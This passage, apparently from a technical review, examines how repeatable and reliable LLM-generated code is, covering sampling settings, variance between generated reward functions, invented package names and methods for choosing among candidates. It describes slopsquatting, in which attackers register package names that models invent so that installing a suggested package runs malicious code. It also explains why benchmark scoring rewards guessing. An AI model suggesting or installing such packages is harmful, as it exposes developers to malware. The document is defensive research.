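Batch invariance is also useful at temperatures above zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that exact repetition then requires both a fixed seed in the sampling program, to repeat the random draws, and batch invariance, to keep the rounding the same. *CoRun* (2026), another method for repeatable output, passed a test of this kind on three models. At a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed, each of 32 prompts gave the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The texts were at most eight tokens long, so matching text alone would be weak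 evidence, since the answers about Feynman agreed for 102 tokens. But the test also required the probability of every chosen token to match exactly, which would normally reveal a difference in rounding long before it changed a word.

Even then, the guarantee covers only one set-up. As Thinking Machines Lab notes, a different graphics processor or software version may give different numbers.

All these options require the developer to run the model on their own server or a rented one they can configure. Users of the leading commercial models have less control than they did in 2023. According to LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to many providers' models, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature while reasoning is on. OpenAI's page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" and none that turns reasoning off, so apparently users cannot set the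 temperature at all.

Anthropic's models have changed in the same direction. In 2025, Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top_p, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various providers, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the newer model supports neither setting and that OpenRouter ignores both. An old script that sets temperature to zero will therefore still run through OpenRouter without an error, and its author may wrongly believe that the output is as repeatable as before.

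The reasoning setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers, not how random the sampling is, so it can't replace temperature. Using different settings also makes models harder to compare. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of 0.4, Claude Opus 5 at high effort, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking switched on. If one gives more consistent code than another, the reason could be the settings or the model itself.

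### Comparing what the code does

The simplest way to compare two functions is to compare their text, but this can be misleading. Here are three small reward functions for DoorKey, in which action 2 is moving forward and action 3 is picking up:

```python
def a(action, reward):
    return reward + 0.2 if action == 3 else reward

def b(action, reward):
    bonus = {3: 0.2}
    return reward + bonus.get(action, 0)

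def c(action, reward):
    return reward + 0.2 if action == 2 else reward
```

Apart from their names, `a` and `c` differ by one character, while `a` and `b` look quite different. Running all three on the same four steps gives the opposite impression, assuming that the environment pays 1 for reaching the goal:

| Step | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Moves forward | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
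| Turns left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves forward onto the goal | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Functions `a` and `b` always agree, and `c` disagrees with them on three of the four steps. Agreement doesn't make `a` and `b` good reward functions, because both give a bonus for every attempt to pick something up, even in an empty square. An agent could stand still and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ouyang and colleagues used both kinds of comparison. For behaviour, they calculated the share of tests on which all five programs gave the same output. At a temperature of 1, the average share was 9% for CodeContests, 27% for APPS and 39% for HumanEval, which has shorter and easier problems. This measure is strict, because a test counts as a disagreement even if only one of the five programs differs. When they compared the programs two at a time, the averages rose to 27%, 47% and 67%. The pairwise figure is better for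 comparing studies, since it does not automatically fall when a study collects more samples.

The differences often determined whether a program worked. On 39.6% of the HumanEval problems, at least one of the five programs passed every test and at least one failed them all.

The method needs some changes for generated components. For a simulator, it is enough to give each candidate the same states and actions and compare the predicted next states. Reward functions are harder to compare because two of them can give different numbers and still encourage the same behaviour. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, although it may affect training. It therefore makes more sense to run the functions on the same recorded episodes and check whether they rank the episodes in the same order. A function that uses a scratchpad, like the five-line DoorKey function, needs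 whole episodes anyway because its output depends on what happened earlier.

Some of the recordings should come from an agent that can already do the task, or from a person or script that does it. An untrained agent in DoorKey hardly ever opens the door, so two functions could look identical on recordings of its behaviour even if one gives a large bonus for opening the door and the other gives none.

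This comparison takes seconds and requires no training, so it is a good way to find out whether ten samples contain ten different ideas or only two. Only training agents and comparing their final performance can show how much the differences matter, because a difference that looks tiny in a table of outputs can have a large effect. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.02 for each forward step was enough to make the agent walk in circles.

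### Dividing the variance between code and training

Final performance depends on both the function and the training seed. Let J be the performance of one run, f the function it used, μ the average over all functions and seeds, and m(f) the average over all seeds with the function f. The distance of a run from the overall average then has two parts:

$$J - \mu = \big(m(f) - \mu\big) + \big(J - m(f)\big)$$

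The variance of J is the average of the square of this distance. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. For any one function, m(f) − μ is a fixed number, and J − m(f) averages zero over the seeds, so the product also averages zero. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(J) = \mathrm{Var}_f\big(m(f)\big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(J \mid f)\big]$$

The first term, the generation variance, measures how much average performance differs between functions. The second, the training variance, measures how much performance differs between runs of the same function.

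Suppose one function leads to success rates of 90% and 100% with two seeds, and another leads to 10% and 20%. The overall average is 55%, and the four runs are 35, 45, 45 and 35 points from it, so the total variance is (1,225 + 2,025 + 2,025 + 1,225)/4 = 1,625. The two functions average 95% and 15%, each 40 points from 55%, so the generation variance is 1,600. Each run is 5 points from its function's average, so the training variance is 25. The two add up to 1,625, and differences in the code account for 98% of the total variance.

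A researcher who trained only on the first function would report about 95% with a small margin of error, however many seeds they used.

### The crossed experiment

Wang and colleagues measured this split in two ways. In the simpler one, they trained with one generated function and ten seeds, then with ten functions and one seed. On DoorKey, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.3 percentage points across seeds and 47.5 points across functions.

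These numbers depend heavily on which function and which seed the researchers held fixed. A function that almost always succeeds or almost always fails will differ little between seeds, while one that succeeds only some of the time might differ a lot. On two continuous-control tasks, this method gave impossible results, with training seeds accounting for 276% and 440% of the total variance. Wang and colleagues treat these figures only as a rough guide to which source of variation is larger.

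Their better method was a crossed design, in which they trained with every combination of five functions and five seeds, or 25 runs per task. All five functions get the same five seeds, so a lucky seed helps them all and does not distort the comparison between them. But even five equally good functions would have slightly different averages over five runs, and the calculation has to subtract this effect:

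$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{gen}} = \frac{MS_{\text{gen}} - MS_{\text{res}}}{R}$$

$MS_{\text{gen}}$ is R times the variance of the functions' averages, R is the number of seeds (here 5), and $MS_{\text{res}}$ is the variance that remains after allowing for the average effect of each function and each seed. An analogous formula gives the variance due to seeds. The subtraction can come out negative, in which case Wang and colleagues set the result to zero. The 95% intervals come from repeating the calculation on random resamples of the functions and seeds:

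| Task | Share due to the function | Share due to the seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The remainder includes cases in which a function works well with some seeds and badly with others. In the two-part split, this counts as training variance, because it appears when the function stays the same and the seed changes. Training variance is therefore the seed column plus the remainder, which is about 4% for DoorKey and 93% for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

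The intervals are very wide because five functions are a small sample. For KeyCorridor, the function could account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. Only DoorKey and Hopper have intervals for the function's share that don't overlap, and the gap between them is small. The choice of function probably matters most on DoorKey and less on Hopper, but the table doesn't support a finer ranking of the tasks.

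Results from the paper's main experiment agree with this. On Hopper, ten runs with the environment's own reward had a standard deviation of 104 points. Ten runs that each used a different generated function had a standard deviation of 101, so changing the function did not noticeably add to the spread. On DoorKey, the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points with the environment's own reward and 47.3 with a different generated function in each run.

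The difference makes sense because Hopper's own reward already gives the agent feedback at every step, which leaves less for a generated function to add. In DoorKey, the agent gets almost nowhere without a bonus for the intermediate steps, so its success depends on whether the generated function supplies a good one. The ten generated-function runs had an average success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, about 52 points, so most of the runs must have either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. The average therefore poorly describes what someone who requests a single function will get.

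The 96% on DoorKey also comes from functions written by one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a later experiment with a more detailed prompt, ten functions by DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 99.5% on DoorKey with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, which leaves very little variance of any kind. Haiku's functions still had a standard deviation of 41.8 points with the same detailed prompt, so the prompt alone did not cause the improvement. But on KeyCorridor, DeepSeek's functions averaged 62.7% with a standard deviation of 39.9 points. A newer model can remove nearly all the variation on one task and leave most of it on another, so developers have to measure it again whenever they change the task or the model.

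### Saving code and reporting results

The safest way to make a result repeatable is to save the generated code. Regenerating the same code would require the same model, software and hardware, even with a temperature of zero and a batch-invariant server, and a provider can withdraw a commercial model at any time. A saved function will run on any computer with Python. Wang and colleagues published their prompts, the model's replies and the accepted functions, so other researchers can repeat the training without calling a language model. Saving the rejected functions as well lets researchers calculate how often the model fails.

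Saved code reproduces one result, but it doesn't show whether the method would work again with new code. For that, researchers need to generate several functions and report the spread between them. If they generate F functions and train with S different seeds for each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{J}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{gen}}}{F} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{F S}$$

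More seeds reduce only the second term, while more functions reduce both. Suppose there is enough computing time for 25 runs on DoorKey, where single runs have a standard deviation of about 47 points and 96% of the variance is due to the function. With one function and 25 seeds, the average would have a standard error of about 46 points, so the extra runs would barely improve the estimate. With five functions and five seeds each, the standard error would be 21 points, and with 25 functions and one seed each, it would be 9. New functions are also the better use of runs on Hopper, but the difference is smaller. The same three plans would give standard errors of about 34, 23 and 20 points of return there, on an average of 485.

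Generating another function takes very little compute compared with training an agent, so there is rarely a good reason to use only one. At least a few of the functions should get several seeds, because with one seed each, generation variance can't be separated from training variance. Anyone claiming that a method of generating functions works has to vary the functions, but someone who plans to use one particular function and wants to know how reliable it is should train with many seeds on that function.

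Ouyang and colleagues looked at 76 papers on code generation with language models and found that only 21% accounted for the same prompt giving different code in their experiments.

Making the output repeatable does not make it correct. On CodeContests, lowering ChatGPT's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of tests on which all five programs agreed from 9% to 37%, but the average share of tests passed was 16% before and 15% after. Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding helped on HumanEval. Compared with the average when sampling at a temperature of 1, it raised the share of problems solved from 84.1% to 89.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 31.8% to 58.5% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. So a low temperature can improve the average quality of the code for some models, but the remaining errors are harder to notice because the model tends to repeat them.

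Fixing the seed has a similar drawback, because it shows only one of the functions the model might have written. Running a batch-invariant server with ten different seeds is more useful, because it gives ten separate samples that anyone with the same set-up can reproduce exactly.

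## Invented content in generated code and how to reduce it

A repeatable function can still import a library that does not exist. Sampling again may not help, because samples can share the same mistake. Invented content therefore needs different remedies from random variation, and the right one depends on why the model invented something and which kind of check would reveal it.

### Why language models invent content

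In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to give high probability to text like that in a huge collection of documents. The collection contains plenty of evidence about which continuation is right for a common subject, but for a rare one, such as the field names in one laboratory's simulator, it may contain only examples of what such names usually look like. `info["has_key"]` looks like a field that a maze program would supply, so a model may well write it without having seen that program's documentation.

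*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a finished statement is valid. Any language model can be used to judge statements by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that judges validity poorly in this way must therefore also make errors when it writes.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The judge sees a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random picks from E. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

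$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of the mixture that the judge misclassifies. δ is the difference between how often the model writes a statement that the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in the training text. It is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could fit the training text better just by rescaling the probabilities of those statements.

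The proof is short. If the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model has given each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model has given them at most 1/|E| each, or at most |V|/|E| in total. Apart from the small difference δ, the rest of the probability that belonged to those statements goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the mixture.

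Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364 and the judge rejects every date. It classifies only the valid date incorrectly, which makes err_iiv one half and δ zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the true rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

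For facts that follow no pattern, the share that appear only once in the training text gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Many facts about code are equally arbitrary. For example, no rule determines that picking up is action 3 in MiniGrid, so this fact has to appear in the model's training text or in the prompt.

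Developers could teach a model to say "I don't know" when they train it further after pretraining. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine score answers as simply right or wrong. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to existing software pass a set of unit tests. *Nature* published a version of their paper in May 2026 with a title that emphasises this part of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

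One proposed remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold for answering. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so an answer with probability p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) on average. This is higher than the 0 for "I don't know" only if p is above 0.9.

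LaRe's checking loop has the same weakness as the tests. It ends as soon as a function runs, even if GPT-4o guessed what some of the numbers meant. A reply with no code, only the statement "the description does not explain column 4", would fail.

The theorem applies only to pretrained models that fit their training text well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. For the models that people use, the explanation therefore rests on how tests are scored. The 2025 paper supports this with an argument about incentives and the survey of ten tests, but it reports no experiment in which different scoring made a model invent less.

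Defining what counts as valid is a more serious difficulty. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 theory avoids this by taking the division between valid statements and errors as given, and it also allows for prompts. But whether an answer is valid still depends only on the prompt and the answer, which Kalai and colleagues list as a limitation.

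Generated code often depends on details the model has never seen. For example, `info["has_key"]` is correct in one maze program and wrong in another, depending on which fields `info` contains. Listing those fields in the prompt can fix this, but more training can't, because the fields vary from program to program.

### What would reveal each kind of invention

Kalai and colleagues separate hallucinations that contradict the prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. For generated code, it is more useful to sort invented content by the check that would reveal it, because the check determines what a developer can do about it.

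A lookup is enough for a package or function that does not exist:

```python
from minigrid_shaping import key_bonus
reward = np.clamp(reward, 0, 1)
```

If generated code imports a package called `minigrid_shaping` that nobody has published, a search of PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, would show that it doesn't exist. Similarly, a list of the functions in NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, would show that it has no `clamp`. NumPy's function is called `clip`, and `clamp` belongs to another library, PyTorch.

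Missing data fields and wrong array shapes are facts about one particular environment, so no public registry lists them, but running the code can reveal them:

```python
if info["door_open"]:
    reward = reward + 0.2
corner = obs[7, 7, 0]
```

The `info` dictionary in the interface that Wang and colleagues use has no `door_open` field, so Python raises an error when it reaches a line that reads `info["door_open"]`. The observation is a 7×7×3 array because the agent sees only a seven-by-seven area, which makes 6 the highest valid index for a square. A model could easily write 7 for an eight-by-eight maze, and Python would raise an error at that line too.

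Only knowledge of the task reveals a wrong index, unit, sign or meaning:

```python
# bonus for an open door straight ahead
if obs[3, 5, 0] == 4 and obs[3, 5, 2] == 1:
    reward = reward + 0.2

upright = abs(angle) < 10            # angle is in radians
reward = reward + distance_to_target
```

In MiniGrid, `obs[3, 5]` describes the square in front of the agent, and an object code of 4 means a door. The door's state is 0 if it is open, 1 if it is closed but unlocked, and 2 if it is locked. Using the key on a locked door opens it at once, so the agent gets no bonus for unlocking it. To get the bonus, the agent has to close the door again. It can then stand in front of the door and collect 0.2 at every step.

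The next line checks whether an angle is below 10, as if it were in degrees. The angle is in radians, between −π and π, so the robot always counts as upright, even when it is lying on its back. The last line adds the distance to a target instead of subtracting it, which rewards the robot for moving away. All of this code runs, and all the names in it exist.

If the model writes `info.get("door_open")` instead, running the code no longer reveals the missing field, as with `has_key` earlier.

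### How often models invent package names

Invented package names are the easiest inventions to count because a registry lists all the real ones. In a study presented at USENIX Security 2025, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

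Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same 39,969 prompts to five newer models in April 2026. About half the prompts were real questions from Stack Overflow and a language model wrote the rest, with an even split between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave 199,840 replies after a few were lost. Churilov counted a name as invented if two different queries to the live registry both found nothing, and found nothing again at least 12 hours later, or if someone registered the name only after the model wrote it.

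| Model | Invented share of packages named | Replies with an invented package | Replies with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

The ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the next, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

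The best rate in the table is practically the same as the best rate in 2024, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo. Commercial models used to do much better than open ones. One leading open model now matches them, but smaller open models may still do much worse. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look too low.

These figures replace higher ones, 4.6% to 6.1%, that Churilov published in May. They are lower mostly because the earlier count treated many correct names as inventions. For example, the line `import cv2` is correct Python, although the package that provides `cv2` is called `opencv-python`.

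Rates also depend heavily on the prompt. In Churilov's test, 2% to 3% of the packages named in answers to the Stack Overflow questions were invented, compared with about 5% in answers to the model-written prompts. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found almost no invented imports in realistic tasks after allowing for cases like `cv2`. Reward functions seldom need more than NumPy and Python's `math` module, so their rate of invented packages is probably lower than the rates in the table.

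Churilov tested five models and found 104 package names that all of them invented. This is strong evidence that samples can agree and still be wrong, even when they come from different companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name.

### Why a package that exists may be unsafe

An invented package name usually causes only an error message. But anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or on npm, the JavaScript registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore prompt a few models, collect the package names they invent, and publish malicious code under one of those names. If a developer later installs the package because a model suggested it, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. According to Hillah and colleagues, Seth Larson of the Python Software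 Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160.

A learning system that installs missing packages automatically is especially exposed. The import error that would have stopped the code instead triggers the download.

Such registrations happen, though not often. Churilov's study identified 2,282 names that did not exist when a model wrote them. About six months later, 25 of these had appeared in a registry, and at least one of the 25 had contained malware. Some of the registrations may be harmless, since researchers also reserve names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

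Churilov's list of the names that all five models invented was accidentally public for most of that time. Only one of its 104 names was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were too small for the study to detect a rise from about 1% unless it reached about 10%.

Checking that a package exists therefore doesn't show that it is safe, or even that it is the right one. In *Names Can Hurt* (August 2026), Raj and Sahu built a detector that looks a name up on PyPI and then examines PyPI's information about the package. They tested it mainly on code from a small Llama model. It flagged 179 package names as hallucinations, counting repeats, and 90 of these already existed on PyPI. A simple lookup would have let through these 90, which Raj and Sahu describe as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

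However, the 90 flags are weaker evidence than they appear, because more than half of them may come from correct import statements. The name `pil` accounts for 36. `import PIL` is the correct way to load Pillow, a popular image library, but `pip install pil` refers to a different package. The names `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` have the same ambiguity and account for another 18. The published counts do not separate imports from installation commands.

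Raj and Sahu also say they have not checked every flagged package by hand, and that their detector may wrongly flag small legitimate projects. The true share of dangerous lookalikes could be far below half, although the confusion over `pil` shows how a real name can lead to the wrong package.

### Describing the interface completely

For reward code, invented fields and misread actions are a bigger worry than invented packages. Wang and colleagues found two recurring failures when Claude Haiku 4.5 worked from a basic prompt. The model misunderstood the interface, and it wrote rewards that the agent could collect without finishing the task. The researchers inspected the functions by eye and do not give a rate.

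The basic prompt described the task, briefly summarized the interface and gave some advice on reward design. The fuller prompt listed all seven actions, explained the three numbers that describe each visible square, and named every field that `info` was guaranteed to contain. Each of three models then wrote ten functions for DoorKey and ten for KeyCorridor, 60 in all. Automated checks found no undocumented fields and no invalid action numbers in these functions or in the later revisions that the team evaluated.

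A result of zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. It also covers only functions that had passed validation. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 29 rejected attempts while revising its functions, and some of those may have contained invented fields. The fuller prompt also included warnings about misreading the interface and badly sized rewards, so the list of fields may not account for all of the improvement. Still, listing the fields is easy and supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to guess.

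Its effect on the trained agents is less certain. With Haiku, average success rose from 58% to 79% on DoorKey and from 31% to 52% on KeyCorridor, but results varied so much between runs that each gain is only slightly larger than its standard error.

More information isn't always better, either. In a test with five seeds per version, removing the `event_text` field, which describes in words what has just happened, raised success on KeyCorridor from 55% to 87%, though results again varied widely. In the generated functions, Haiku sometimes wrote overly specific rules when it had `event_text` and relied more on the agent's position and the object it was carrying when it didn't, which may explain the improvement.

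A complete description of the environment doesn't cover which packages exist, so it doesn't prevent invented packages and functions. It can prevent mistakes about what a value means only if it includes the conventions, such as that a door state of 0 means open or that angles are in radians. Even then, the model can misuse a number it has identified correctly. GPT-4o's function for HumanoidStandup read the right four numbers for the torso's orientation but still gave an upside-down torso the top score.

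### Restricting the names a model can use

The simplest restriction is a fixed list of allowed imports. Wang and colleagues run each generated function in an environment that contains only `math` and a few basic operations such as `abs`, `min` and `max`. Code that imports anything else fails, whether or not the package exists. The system never installs anything, so an attacker cannot exploit an invented package name. A short reward function rarely needs other libraries.

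Checking code against a list of packages does not verify the functions inside them, so it would miss `math.clamp`, which would fail only when Python reached the line. A developer can catch such errors by also looking up each function name. Neither check catches missing fields, wrong shapes or wrong meanings.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the restriction earlier, while the model is writing. The PackMonitor program scans the output for an installation command such as `pip install`, then checks every possible next token against a list of real packages until the package name is complete. If a token would produce a string that no real name begins with, the program sets that token's score to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it a probability of zero.

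Suppose the list contains only `minigrid`, `gymnasium` and `numpy`, and the model has written `mini`. The next token can be `grid` but not `maze`. The model can't stop at `mini` either, because the program lets a name end only when it matches a full entry. PyPI has more than 700,000 names, so PackMonitor compiles them into a lookup structure in advance and reuses it for every request.

The rate of invented packages fell to zero for all five models Liu and colleagues tested, and each reply took only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer. Other remedies were less effective. In results they cite, adding real package names to the prompt reduced one model's rate from 16.1% to 12.2%, and asking another model to check its own answer reduced its rate from 26.3% to 25.5%. Retraining on correct examples lowered the rate to 2.7% for some models, but it can make a model worse at programming in general.

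The method guarantees the zero, much like LaRe's executable rate of 100%, but it doesn't guarantee that the model chose the right package. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model suggests `google-protobuf` for a library whose import path is `google.protobuf`. If that name is not on the list, PackMonitor forces the model to finish with a name that is. The result may be a real package unrelated to the task, which only a knowledgeable reader would notice, whereas a lookup would have caught the original error. A malicious package also passes if it was in the registry when the developers copied the list.

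PackMonitor works only while the model is writing an installation command, and reward functions rarely contain one. It also needs access to the scores of individual tokens, so developers who use a commercial model through its provider generally can't add it themselves.

The same idea could work for data fields. The `info` dictionary for the mazes has five documented fields, so a program could allow only those five names after `info["`. This would rule out `has_key` and `door_open`, but it would not help with the choice between action 2 and action 3, because both are valid. Liu and colleagues mention similar earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues, which steers a model away from functions unavailable in the surrounding software.

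### Asking the model to state its assumptions

Errors of meaning are hard to find partly because the code doesn't show how the model interpreted a number. The prompt can require the model to list each field, index and unit it uses, with its meaning and where the description gives that meaning. A note such as "action 2 picks up an object" is easy to compare with the documentation, whereas a reader who saw only `action == 2` might not think to check. If the list also covers packages and functions, it could reveal all three kinds of invention, which neither a description of the interface nor a restriction on names can do.

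The list is useful only if someone checks it. If the model has misread an action, the list will probably give the wrong meaning with no sign of doubt. The list may also not match the code. A 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that a model's explanation can leave out factors that influenced its answer. No one seems to have measured how much such lists improve reward code.

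The prompt should also allow the model to leave something out. For example, it could let the model omit any bonus that depends on an undocumented field, and ask it to report the missing information instead. This would make "I don't know" an acceptable answer, which it isn't on most tests. The developer can then complete the description and ask again.

Some assumptions can be written into the code, where a program can check them. MiniGrid names its actions, so a function can use `Actions.pickup` instead of 3. A made-up name such as `Actions.grab` then fails a lookup, whereas a wrong number would go unnoticed. This works for actions and object types, but it doesn't catch sign errors or misjudged units because they have no name to look up.

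## Producing several candidates, then choosing or merging them

A complete prompt supplies facts that the model would otherwise guess, but some replies will still be poor. Developers therefore often collect several candidates and then do one of three things with them:

| Use of the candidates | What it needs | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one that passes a check | A check that accepts good code and rejects bad code | Detectable faults that only some candidates have |
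| Keep the one that most others agree with | A way to tell whether two candidates agree | Mistakes that differ between candidates |
| Merge them into a new one | A model or a rule to combine them, and a fresh check of the result | Omissions |

If every candidate contains the same mistake, a good check will reject them all, but agreement and merging will usually preserve it.

### Keeping a candidate that passes a check

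Let p be the probability that one reply is good. A reply is bad with probability 1 − p, and n independent replies are all bad with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one is good is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each sample has probability p = 0.2 of being good, five samples include at least one good one 67% of the time. Sixteen samples, the number Eureka draws in each round, include at least one 97% of the time.

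The p in this formula applies to a single prompt. Benchmarks usually report an average over many problems, and using that average as p can greatly overestimate the chance of success. Suppose a model misunderstands half of all tasks and never writes good code for them, but succeeds 40% of the time on the rest. Its average is 20%. Five samples contain a good one for only 46% of the tasks, and sixteen for 50%. More samples can't raise that figure further because the model misunderstands the remaining tasks every time.

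Real results show the same pattern. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, tested Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A single program was correct 16.9% of the time, so the formula predicts that ten samples would include a correct one for 84% of the problems, but they did so for only 29%.

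For a single task, the formula errs in the other direction if p is itself an estimate from a few samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the result is then too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so guessing p too high adds less than guessing it too low takes away. The paper's remedy is to count. If c of N functions are good, the share of all groups of k functions that contain a good one is

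$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With two good functions out of ten and groups of five, this is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, whereas 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 67%.

Both formulas cover only whether a good candidate exists, and it still has to be identified. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, is an extreme case. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), it generated up to millions of programs for each problem and kept those that passed the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands, and the system could submit only ten. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed.

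Reward functions don't usually come with example tests, and a check that accepts some bad functions limits how much extra samples can achieve.

### Keeping the candidate that most others agree with

When there are no known answers to check against, agreement between samples is some evidence that an answer is right. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve the same problem step by step many times. Their method, self-consistency, compares only the final answers and returns the most common one. If five solutions end in 12, 15, 12, 9 and 12, it returns 12. The idea is that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to various wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, choosing the most common answer from 40 solutions raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model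 from 56.5% to 74.4%.

To see what voting does, suppose that there is only one possible wrong answer, and that each of five independent votes is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, and they add up to 0.68. For p = 0.4, the total is 0.32. Voting therefore raises accuracy when the model is usually right and lowers it when the model is usually wrong.

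Voting does worst when all the wrong samples give the same answer. Suppose instead that the right answer still has a probability of 0.4, but the other 0.6 is spread evenly over six different wrong answers. The right answer then wins a vote of five about 60% of the time, if ties are broken at random. So voting can help even a model that is wrong more than half the time, provided its mistakes are scattered.

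### Comparing programs by their outputs

Self-consistency requires final answers that can be compared directly. Voting on program text works poorly because programs that look different can behave identically, as two of the three small DoorKey functions did. Several methods from 2022 therefore run all the candidates on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

AlphaCode used a second model to write test inputs. It grouped the programs that gave the same outputs and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This method didn't require knowing the correct outputs. Even an invalid input could be useful, because it only needed to make programs behave differently.

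*Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduced MBR-Exec, which runs the candidate programs and picks the one that differs from the fewest others. Two programs count as different if their outputs differ on at least one input, and a program that crashes counts as different from all the others. On Spider, a benchmark for writing database queries, choosing among 25 samples this way gave 63.6% accuracy, compared with 50.8% for greedy decoding.

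CodeT also has the model write the expected outputs, so each test is a guess about what the right program would do. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a function that should return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests but is alone in its group, which scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks one of the first two.

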